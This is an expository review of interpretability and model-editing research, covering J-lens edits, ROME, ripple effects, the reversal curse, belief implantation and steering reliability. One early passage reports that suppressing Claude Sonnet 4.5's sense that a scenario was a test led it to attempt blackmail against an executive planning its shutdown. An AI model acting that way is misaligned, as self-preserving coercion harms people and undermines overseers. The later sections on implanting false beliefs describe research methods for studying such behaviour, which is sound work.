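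The early representation therefore seems necessary for avoiding France but not for naming it. Naming may still use that representation when it is intact. The edit stops at 54% of the model's depth, so the later layers can still derive "France" from the croissants and the tower, which may make up for the loss.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed what Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to believe about its situation. The model played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none of 180 without the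 suppression.

We would expect roughly this result if the removed directions represented the belief that the scenario was fictional. Part of the drop from 71% to 3% is less informative, because the edit suppressed words like "testing" that the model would have needed to express the belief. The blackmail attempts are more informative, but there were few of them. Suppressing an equally active set of unrelated words would show whether the attempts depended on this belief.

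### The Spanish passage

If suppression removes one ability and spares another, the second may simply be easier. Gurnee and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using a swap and asking different things about the same fact. They took eight prose passages whose language is obvious but never stated. Over the tokens of the question or instruction, they exchanged the J-lens direction for the passage's language with that for another. These are the results for a Spanish passage and a swap with French:

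| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages? (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

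Across the eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question followed the swap in essentially every trial, while the outputs on the last two tasks hardly changed. Yet "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks. The J-lens can therefore detect information that the model uses for some tasks and not for others.

The inserted sentence is weaker evidence than it appears. Gurnee and colleagues find it notable that the model still detects a French sentence in a Spanish text after they change its representation of the surrounding language from Spanish to French. But the swap also changes French to Spanish. If it affected the whole passage, the model would represent a French text with a Spanish sentence, and "yes" would still be correct. If it affects only the question, the model can still find the mismatch in the passage.

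The continuation is better evidence. Here too the model can attend to the Spanish words, which the edit doesn't change, but it could also do so when asked to name the language, and there its answer followed the edit. *J-Space* interprets the difference as a sign that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, one for routine language processing and another for answering questions about the fact.

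### Counting the characters in a line

A second experiment concerns a fact that the model uses without any visible trace in the J-space. When a text's lines are roughly equal in length, the model has to track how many characters a line contains to predict where it ends. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven such passages and gave the model one of three tasks: continue the text, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of that number written as a word.

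In one passage, the model broke the line at about the right column, but the J-lens showed no numbers in the prompt. When the model was asked for the line's length, it answered "46", and the J-lens showed numbers at twenty positions. It showed them at even more positions when the model had to give the first letter of the number's name, "F", although that answer is a letter. The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line break did not move. An exact replacement would have given 66, so the model apparently represents a range of nearby numbers rather than a single count.

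The swap left the line break unchanged, which is weak evidence on its own because the J-lens found no numbers to swap. But the model broke the line in about the right place, so it must have represented the length in some other form. Asking about the length seems to make the model translate that form into words.

Similarly, the model can evidently use a grammatical property without representing its name. When a gap in the text called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens. The label appeared at three positions in the same text when the researchers asked for the next word's part of speech.

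### One world state or several?

These results could be evidence against a single model of the world. After the swap, Claude continues a passage in Spanish but would call the same passage French. If Claude used one representation of the language for both tasks, the swap should have changed both outputs or neither. Claude seems to represent the language in at least two places, and an experimenter can change one without changing the other. This counts against the strongest version of the third claim, that one representation serves many tasks, and makes the fifth, coherence, less safe to assume.

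In a commentary that appears alongside one by Dehaene and colleagues, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that the J-space contains representations the model can use for reasoning and report, but they aren't yet convinced that these form a unified stream. Different representations could become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on each other. The J-lens would still find them all if each made some word more probable.

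Alternatively, the edit may have created the disagreement. If someone bends the needle of a car's speedometer, the driver will misreport the speed, but that doesn't show that the speedometer is wrong on ordinary journeys. Likewise, "Spanish" in the J-space may be a label that the model derives from its other representations of the text and that normally matches them. A model can store the same fact in more than one place and still be coherent, as long as those representations agree.

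I find the second interpretation more plausible for the language of a passage, because the language is usually obvious from the text and a model that often mislabeled it would make conspicuous mistakes. I'm less sure about facts that a text only hints at, since the two representations could encode different answers.

Even without an edit, a model's representation of a property's name can change much more than its representation of the property itself. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. They ran similar tests on verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations. A probe for the property itself, with its J-space part removed, moved by about one standard deviation at most, compared with three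 to six for examples that really had the property.

This separation occurs without any edit to the model, but it is hardly a contradiction. The instruction asked the model to imagine something false, and a coherent model should keep what it imagines apart from what it reads. Dehaene and colleagues cite a more troubling case from earlier work at Anthropic, in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. No edit caused this mismatch, though it concerns the model's own workings rather than the outside world.

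Distinguishing between the two interpretations would require cases in which the representations could disagree without any edit. Passages in Galician, which is close to both Spanish and Portuguese, might work. For each passage, researchers could measure which language is represented in the J-space and, with a separate probe, in the rest of the activation. They could then record which language the model names and which it continues in. If the two measurements often differed, and each predicted a different one of these outputs, the model would have two states that nothing keeps in agreement. If they matched even on the hardest passages, the disagreement after the Spanish swap would look like a product of the edit.

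Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which they put a blend of the inputs for two countries at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation reflected the mixture. About halfway through the network, the J-space part represented just one of the countries in most trials, while the rest of the activation often still reflected the mixture. Somewhat later, the rest mostly represented one country too. The crucial question is whether both parts represent the same country in each trial.

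Researchers could also change the representation of the language outside the J-space while the model reads the passage, and leave the label free to change. If the model then wrote in French and called the passage French, the two representations would have a common source. If it wrote in French but still called the passage Spanish, they would be separate in a much stronger sense than the existing swap can show.

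## Changing facts in the weights: whether the consequences follow

All the edits described so far are temporary. Swapping "France" for "China" leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the swap doesn't affect the next text it processes. A model's lasting knowledge must lie in its weights, and researchers can change those too. This allows a harder test of coherence, because if the model has a coherent picture, changing one fact should also change whatever follows from it.

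Suppose someone edits a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its other answers that depend on the tower's location should then change too. The tower is now in Italy, near the Colosseum instead of the Louvre, and a visitor from Berlin has to travel south rather than west to reach it. The tower should also move from lists of Paris's landmarks to lists of Rome's. Answers that don't depend on its location should stay the same. The tower is still made of iron and about 330 metres tall, the Louvre is still in Paris, and Paris is still the capital of France.

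Some questions about an edited fact have no clear answer, even for a person. The Eiffel Tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris, so if an edit places it in another city, either someone moved it later or the history of the fair is different too. The edit doesn't specify which, so a fair test has to avoid such questions or supply the background.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

The best-known method for such edits is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test an idea about where models store facts. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the activation at each token separately.

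Meng and colleagues tested which parts matter by running a model three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". In the first run, they recorded all the activations. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model usually stopped predicting "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single activation to its value from the first run. If this makes "Seattle" probable again, the restored activation carries information needed for the answer.

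They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of these points. At that token, the feed-forward parts of the middle layers contributed much more than the attention parts.

Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that a feed-forward layer works like a look-up table. A vector k, the key, represents the subject. The layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and the result Wk, the value, contains what the layer retrieves about that subject. ROME changes one entry in this table in three steps:

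1. It finds the key for "Eiffel Tower" by averaging over 50 short random texts that end in the name.
2. It searches for a value v that makes "Rome" the probable answer when the layer outputs it. The search also tries to preserve the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. It changes the weights so that the key now retrieves this value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

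The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and using it disturbs other entries as little as possible. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. The change has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row.

The edit can also change the values of other subjects if their keys point in overlapping directions, a problem that suppression shares. For example, suppose we ignore C and the Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value exactly, but if the Louvre has the key (0.6, 0.8), its value shifts by 60% of the change meant for the tower.

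On a set of 7,500 false facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one almost every time, and for 96.4% of paraphrased questions. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer remained more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. When ordinary further training on the new fact was used instead of ROME, that figure fell to 40.4%.

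Some consequences seemed to follow as well. After Meng and colleagues edited a model to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, it generated text saying that he had collaborated with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine. Both claims are consistent with a career in medicine, but nothing in the edit implies a vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible new claims with no basis in evidence.

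### Ripple effects

Paraphrases test only the edited fact. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested the consequences of an edit, using 4,000 edits based on the public database Wikidata. They edited four models with 1.5 billion to 20 billion weights, using ROME and two other methods. They counted a question only if the edit had worked and the unedited model could already answer questions about the other facts needed. For instance, a model that could not name Rome's river would not be marked down for failing to name the river near the relocated tower.

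The table illustrates four of their six kinds of question with the Eiffel Tower and shows the average accuracy after ROME edits to GPT-2 XL.

| What the question tests | Correct answer after the move to Rome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | The tower is in Italy | 26.5% |
| Two steps, from the tower onwards | The river in the tower's city is the Tiber | 37.9% |
| Two steps, by way of the tower | Gustave Eiffel's best-known work is in Rome | 37.7% |
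| Other facts about the tower | It is still made of iron | 37.6% |

Across all models and methods, average scores on the full test ranged from 38% to 66%. Edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. Later papers differ on what is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) identifies two-step questions as the hardest and reports that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, while *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies logical consequences. The GPT-2 results suggest that the answer depends on the editing method, because MEND, which trains a second network to compute the edit, did better than ROME on logical consequences and much worse on two-step questions.

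Meng and colleagues had checked only whether other subjects kept their facts, so their good results don't contradict the low score for other facts about the same subject. The formula may explain this low score. In a question that begins with "The Eiffel Tower", the model processes the name before it reaches the rest of the question, so the edited layer returns the same value whether the question is about the tower's city or its material. By replacing this value, ROME may also overwrite much of what the layer used to retrieve about the tower.

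The search for v is also weak because it accepts any value that makes "Rome" the answer to one kind of question, even if the model would have learned a different value for a tower that really stood in Rome. With a value that mainly promotes the word "Rome", the model would pass the paraphrase test but fail on questions about Italy and the Tiber.

These failures have two broad explanations. The model may lack a connected representation of the world, so that nothing in it links the tower's city to its country. Or the model may be able to retrieve the fact by several routes, as it can with the language of a passage, and the edit changed only one of them.

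Cohen and colleagues have some evidence that the models do contain the connections. They put the new fact into the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", and left the weights unchanged. On average, this scored higher than ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA. The same model could therefore work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt. It must have contained enough of the connecting facts, but the edit did not make it use them.

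Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures for each of three models after ROME edits. Only 20.5% to 27% were the old answer, which we would expect the models to keep giving if the other routes had survived intact. The rest were answers like "unknown", a wrong name or unrelated text. The sample seems to include questions whose answers should not have changed, where the old answer would have been correct and so not counted as a failure. These figures therefore probably understate how often the old routes still determine the answer, but they also suggest that much of the problem is damage to the model.

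### Storage and editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give a reason to expect parts of the old fact to remain after an edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, by restoring activations as Meng and colleagues had done. Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and its successor normally edit. Yet using ROME at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, and using it at any other layer they tested except the last achieved more than 96%.

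The tracing results were almost no help in choosing where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. This is partly a ceiling effect, because editing works nearly perfectly at almost every layer and leaves little variation to explain. But the finding also held for paraphrased questions and for other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across all the tasks and methods tested, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

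Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. If so, an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute without removing it. This fits the view that edits change one route to a fact, because ROME only ensures that the model gives the new answer to questions like the one the edit was optimised for. The older contributions may still affect the answer to a question that uses the fact differently.

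It also means that a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored. Meng and colleagues had taken ROME's success in the middle layers as confirmation of their look-up account. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing results and editing results are answers to different questions, though they don't dispute that these layers carry factual information.

The models in these studies date from 2019 to 2023, and larger models did better in the ripple tests, so the scores shouldn't be applied to current systems. Some newer editing studies still use models from that period. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements, uses GPT-2 XL for its main experiments and the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for a smaller one.

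### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models often fail to connect a new fact properly even when they learn it by ordinary training, so weight edits may not fail just because they are artificial. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked questions such as who composed the piece, but its accuracy fell to 0.1% when the question gave the name and asked for the description.

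Names are easier to reproduce exactly than descriptions, which could explain part of this gap. But when the training facts put the name first, the model never produced the right name from the description, and gave it no higher probability than a random name from the training facts. Larger models and models that saw other facts in both orders did no better.

The effect also appears in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues asked it to name the child of those parents, it succeeded only 33% of the time. It could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. GPT-4's training may have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern. This is probably because people mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer when writing about Tom Cruise, and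 seldom the reverse.

Models easily conclude that B is A when the prompt contains "A is B", so the failure concerns what training stores in the weights. Berglund and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B from A. This may change the representation of A to include B, but nothing rewards a matching change to the representation of B.

ROME has the same limitation for a more obvious reason. It edits the entry for "Eiffel Tower", which the model doesn't look up when asked about the famous iron tower in Rome. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing an association in both directions takes two edits.

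*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) later traced the curse to how models are trained. It compared Llama with GLM, which has a different training objective. On one set of reversed questions, GLM reached about 80% accuracy and Llama 0%. A modified training method then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that more ordinary training text doesn't fix the reversal curse. The problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens because most facts appear only rarely, and then often in only one order. The paper's remedy is to train on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions, so a transformer can evidently store a fact in both directions when trained on both.

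### A city known by its distances

Training can also connect a new fact to old knowledge without anyone stating the connection. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337". Each name secretly stood for a real city, and City 50337 was Paris. They report that the training examples also included compass directions. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't infer the answer from a nearby city, and the distances contained random errors so that it couldn't match them to memorised figures.

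The trained models then answered questions about which city this was, which country it was in and what people ate there. None of the training examples contained such questions or their answers. Across ten trained models, the correct answers were consistently more probable for questions about this city than for the same questions about the other unnamed cities, which rules out a general preference for "Paris" or "France". GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it saw up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training on them and answered without written reasoning. The trained models therefore seem to have identified the city during training rather than when they answered.

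Unlike in the reversal curse, consequences followed here that the training never mentioned. One possible reason is that the training rewarded the model for getting thousands of different distances right. The model could have learned each distance separately, but making its representation of "City 50337" resemble that of Paris would help with all of them. It could then use what it already had about Paris to answer questions about the country and the food.

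The result is some of the best evidence in this section for a connected picture, but the picture was incomplete. The models' predictions for distant cities were off by 283 kilometres on average, and their predictions for cities within 2,000 kilometres were worse. Treutlein and colleagues think the models had trouble outputting distances shorter than any in their training. A model that had identified City 50337 as Paris and fully used that fact should have had no such trouble, because it could have given the distances from Paris.

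In another task, models learned unnamed mathematical functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. Although they were trained only to produce outputs, they could often state a function's definition and compute its inverse. However, they failed to learn some functions at all, and Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, particularly when smaller models have to learn complex structures.

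### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared weight edits, prompts and training as ways to implant 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. They worked mostly with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They edited the weights with AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME. For the prompts, they had another model write 20 versions and kept the most convincing. For training, they generated 40,000 documents per claim, such as news articles and textbook passages written as if the claim were true, and mixed them with ordinary web pages.

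One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether models had absorbed this and could do more than repeat the number, Slocum and colleagues asked them for smart oven code, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually answered as if the claim were true, but models with edited weights mostly didn't.

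The prompted models often went back to the true claim when they were told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against the false one over several turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept asserting the false claim and sometimes argued for it against the other model. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In one case, Qwen3's reasoning mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

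A probe trained to distinguish true from false statements classified most claims implanted by documents as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted claims, which the model abandoned under questioning, so the probe's result is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a claim. Slocum and colleagues then searched a smaller Llama model for any direction that would reveal the implanted falsehoods. They found one for most of them. The only exceptions were plausible news items, including all those set after the model's original training data ended. This second probe may have detected traces of artificial documents rather than disbelief, though the researchers tried to rule this out by also implanting true facts.

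The trained model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but when asked to find errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The model could use either version of gravity, and the form of the question determined which one it used. This is direct evidence against the fifth claim, coherence, for at least this piece of knowledge.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to weight editing. AlphaEdit links one subject to one object, but these claims were stories several paragraphs long, so the researchers had to split them into short sentences. A sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is too short to identify the amendment, and longer versions made the key that AlphaEdit uses to identify the subject less distinct. Adding more rewordings of each sentence didn't consistently help.

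Even a small change to the weights can implant a belief deeply. Slocum and colleagues also restricted document training to rank-one changes, the kind ROME makes, and it still implanted strong beliefs when they trained for ten passes instead of one. However, this type of training usually changes many layers at once, while ROME changes only one.

Varied documents mattered more than realistic ones. When the researchers made the documents more varied but kept their number at 40,000, answers about consequences improved greatly, while answers to direct questions hardly changed. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to teach the claim itself. The view that there are several routes predicts this result, because each type of document trains a different way of using the fact.

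The later paper *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to get the same effect from a prompt. It trained a model on documents that followed from facts in a marked part of its prompt, so that the model would learn to accept any facts placed there. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model gave up the facts more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single claim.

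### A missing picture or a missed route

The view that models have no connected picture can't explain how GPT-3.5 worked out an unnamed city's country from distances, or why LLaMA works out many more consequences from a prompt than from edited weights. But missed routes to old knowledge can't explain every failure either. Uriah Hawthorne doesn't exist, so the model had no older knowledge of him to compete with the new fact, and it still couldn't answer the reverse question.

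The weights may instead hold a fact as a set of one-way associations that agree mainly because the training text states the fact in many ways. Coherence would then be strong for Paris, which people write about in many ways, and weak for Mary Lee Pfeiffer. An edit to a well-known fact would also have to compete with the most old associations. This fits a result from Cohen and colleagues, who found that ROME edits to GPT-J led to the right logical consequences in 53.8% of cases for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones.

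It remains unclear how many consequences of a new fact a model works out by itself. Slocum and colleagues generated their documents from detailed descriptions that included implications of each claim, so the training may have taught some of the tested consequences directly. A stricter experiment would train one model on varied documents that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome but never mention Italy, the Colosseum or any journey to the tower, and a second model on documents that also mention all three. If both models then gave the country, nearby landmarks and directions that fit Rome, the first would have drawn on what it already knew about the city. If only the second did, its answers would have come from the documents.

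## What an intervention can fail to show

ROME can change a fact by editing almost any layer of a model, even one where tracing shows no sign of the fact. An edit can therefore succeed without changing what the model normally relies on. This is also a problem for edits to activations, because most of the evidence so far comes from experimenters who change something inside the model, get the predicted answer, and conclude that the model normally uses what they changed.

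### An edit that opens an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this conclusion can fail in a network small enough to calculate by hand. It receives a number x and computes three internal values and an output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input. The first internal value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. The third carries all the information from the input to the output.

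Suppose the input is 1, and an experimenter wants the network to act as if the input were 5. A common method, called patching, replaces the activation's strength along some direction with its strength in a run on input 5. Patching the third value turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching the first gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching the second changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs.

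Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between the first value and the second. The activation's strength along v is 1/√2 in one run and 5/√2 in the other, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the desired answer, although the third value never changed. The patch used the variation in the first value to change the second, which stays fixed on all ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the experimenter has activated a dormant route and mistakes it for the normal one.

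Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2. Their texts describe Mary and John going to a store, then name John again as he gives something away, and the model correctly adds "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier work had shown that the model relies on whether the repeated name comes first or second, and that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes almost nothing. They used distributed alignment search, a method that optimises a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended, both inside this feed-forward part and in the residual stream after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

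| What the patch replaced | Feed-forward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The optimised direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later computations ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The three patches have roughly the same effect in the residual stream. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depends on variation that the rest of the model ignores, and replacing the whole activation even makes the model slightly more confident. Makelov and colleagues also found an even more effective direction there after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A successful patch there is therefore hardly evidence of anything the layer has learned.

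Similar directions made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues also show that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an edit along one such direction. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which several of them had helped develop. They see the supposed illusions as facts about distributed representations. Activations vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually contain some of this variation, and removing it can make the direction look bad.

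They demonstrate this on the small network. Its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only the part of a direction that points along these weights affects the output. For the third value, whose direction is (0, 0, 1), this part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction the network actually uses.

The same calculation for the diagonal direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the result for the real route. If the experimenter first rescales the remaining part to length 1, both directions give exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the real route look worse. Neither version of the test can identify the real route in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are artificial here, because rotating the coordinates makes the diagonal direction and the third value swap roles. But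 in GPT-2, the alternatives lie in different components, so a rotation within one component can't swap them.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 evidence. The feed-forward patch changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. They point out that a 50% reduction in preference can be as small as a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But on average the model prefers the right name by about 33 to 1, and the patch reduces this to between 6 and 7 to 1, a large effect for one component among several.

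Wu and colleagues' objection to the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. The search optimised each direction for one pair of facts, and the test used the same pair. A direction that makes the model output "Rome" regardless of the question would pass this test. They argue for searching with many examples and testing on different ones.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues also expect such directions to be common, and Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The abstract of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* now attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to such edits. Whatever we call the effect, an edit that works only through a dormant route isn't evidence of what the model does with ordinary text.

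### How often edits use dormant routes

Edits can easily produce activations that no ordinary input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric reason. Suppose the activations for some concept fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. If an experimenter takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They found similar departures in real models with edits built from averages, with sparse autoencoders and with distributed alignment search. They also note that some experiments by Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature values by as much as 15. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can mislead the experimenter if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

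Nobody knows all the routes in a real model, so it is hard to tell whether an edit depended on one that is normally inactive. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then switched the routes off after an edit to determine whether the edit had depended on them.

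One task was to choose "he" or "she" after texts such as "The king from Paris said that". Distributed alignment search ran on models with planted routes that pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. Those routes produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the search's successes on this task, so the search reliably finds a hidden route if there is one. Checking how far the edited activation was from ordinary ones did worse than chance at identifying these false successes. Their edited activations were, if anything, closer to ordinary ones than those in genuine successes.

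A better check was to keep later neurons within the range they have on ordinary inputs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons leaving this range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on the task of choosing between "is" and "are" when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real information. The check can miss routes in which each neuron stays within its range but the combination is unusual, so even the low figures don't rule out hidden routes.

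These edits were all made in the residual stream, as were most of the activation edits in earlier sections. Makelov and colleagues also consider the residual stream safer than the inside of a feed-forward layer. An edit is also less exposed to the problem when the experimenter finds its direction without optimising for the answer. The J-lens is an intermediate case. It selects directions for their effect on the output, but across unrelated texts, so the direction for "ant" can't have been tuned to produce "6" in a question about legs.

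### One vector, four tasks

Even if the model normally uses an edited direction, the direction may not stand for a single concept. According to the linear representation hypothesis, it does. The hypothesis usually includes two further claims: a larger multiple of a direction means more of the concept, and the sum of two directions means both concepts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found counterexamples to both claims in common language models. He optimised a vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing text with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly he adds it. He also found two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third.

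Later layers can respond to a vector at one strength but not another because they aren't linear. For example, a group of neurons with different activation thresholds can respond to a vector at strength 3 but not at strength 6, and another group can do the reverse.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt used optimisation to find vectors with strange properties. He replies that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is odd too, and so is a direction from a sparse autoencoder. Optimised vectors also steer better and damage the quality of the text less. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

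Liu and Chen's results suggest that closeness to ordinary activations is a poor guide to whether an edit works for the right reason. It also matters how the vector was found. If researchers search for a vector that produces four behaviours, its success in producing them is little evidence of what it normally represents. But if they average activations from texts about China, without using any information about capitals, and the resulting vector changes "Paris" to "Beijing", that success can't be explained by a search for a vector with that effect.

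Hewitt's results therefore don't undermine the successful swaps built from averages, at the strengths where researchers tested them, and he acknowledges that some directions may behave linearly. But his results do cast doubt on any extrapolation from those tests. Golden Gate Claude ran with a feature at ten times its normal maximum, and its behaviour at that strength may not reflect what the feature does at ordinary strengths. Combining edits is risky for the same reason. Even if "above" and "right" each steer correctly, their sum may not mean "above and to the right", so an experimenter has to test it separately.

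### Averages that hide opposite effects

Steering can also work on average while failing in many individual cases. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested it on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about traits or opinions, such as whether a model believes that humans aren't watching it. For each set, they built a vector by subtracting the average activations for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. They added this vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how steadily the model's preference moved towards the answer with the trait.

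On several sets of questions, steering moved the preference the wrong way for almost half of them. An average can hide this. If steering raises the preference by 3 points on 55% of questions and lowers it by 2 points on the rest, the average still rises by 0.75 points.

Part of the variation came from the question format. On some question sets, steering worked better when the answer with the trait was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. Some of a trait vector's effect may therefore come from the answer letters.

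The vectors transferred fairly well to new prompts, such as ones where the user asked for the opposite behaviour. The rank correlation between how well a vector worked on the original prompts and on the changed ones was 0.891 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and 0.694 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Largely the same traits were easy to steer in both models, with a correlation of 0.769 on the original prompts. This suggests that steering fails mainly because of the traits and the questions, not because one model is unusual. But both models are small and old by current standards, so the failure rates may not apply to newer ones.

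A trait that makes sense to a person may not correspond to any one direction in the model. If the activations for two pairs of answers differ by (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average difference is (1, 0), which matches neither. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering works better when the individual differences point in similar directions, and Braun (2026) reports the same link in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The first paper also compared seven ways of writing the prompts. All of them helped on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs.

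The choice of measure also matters. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* describes an evaluation in which Pres and colleagues used standardised comparisons and proper baselines. They found steering less effective for a variety of behaviours than earlier work had reported.

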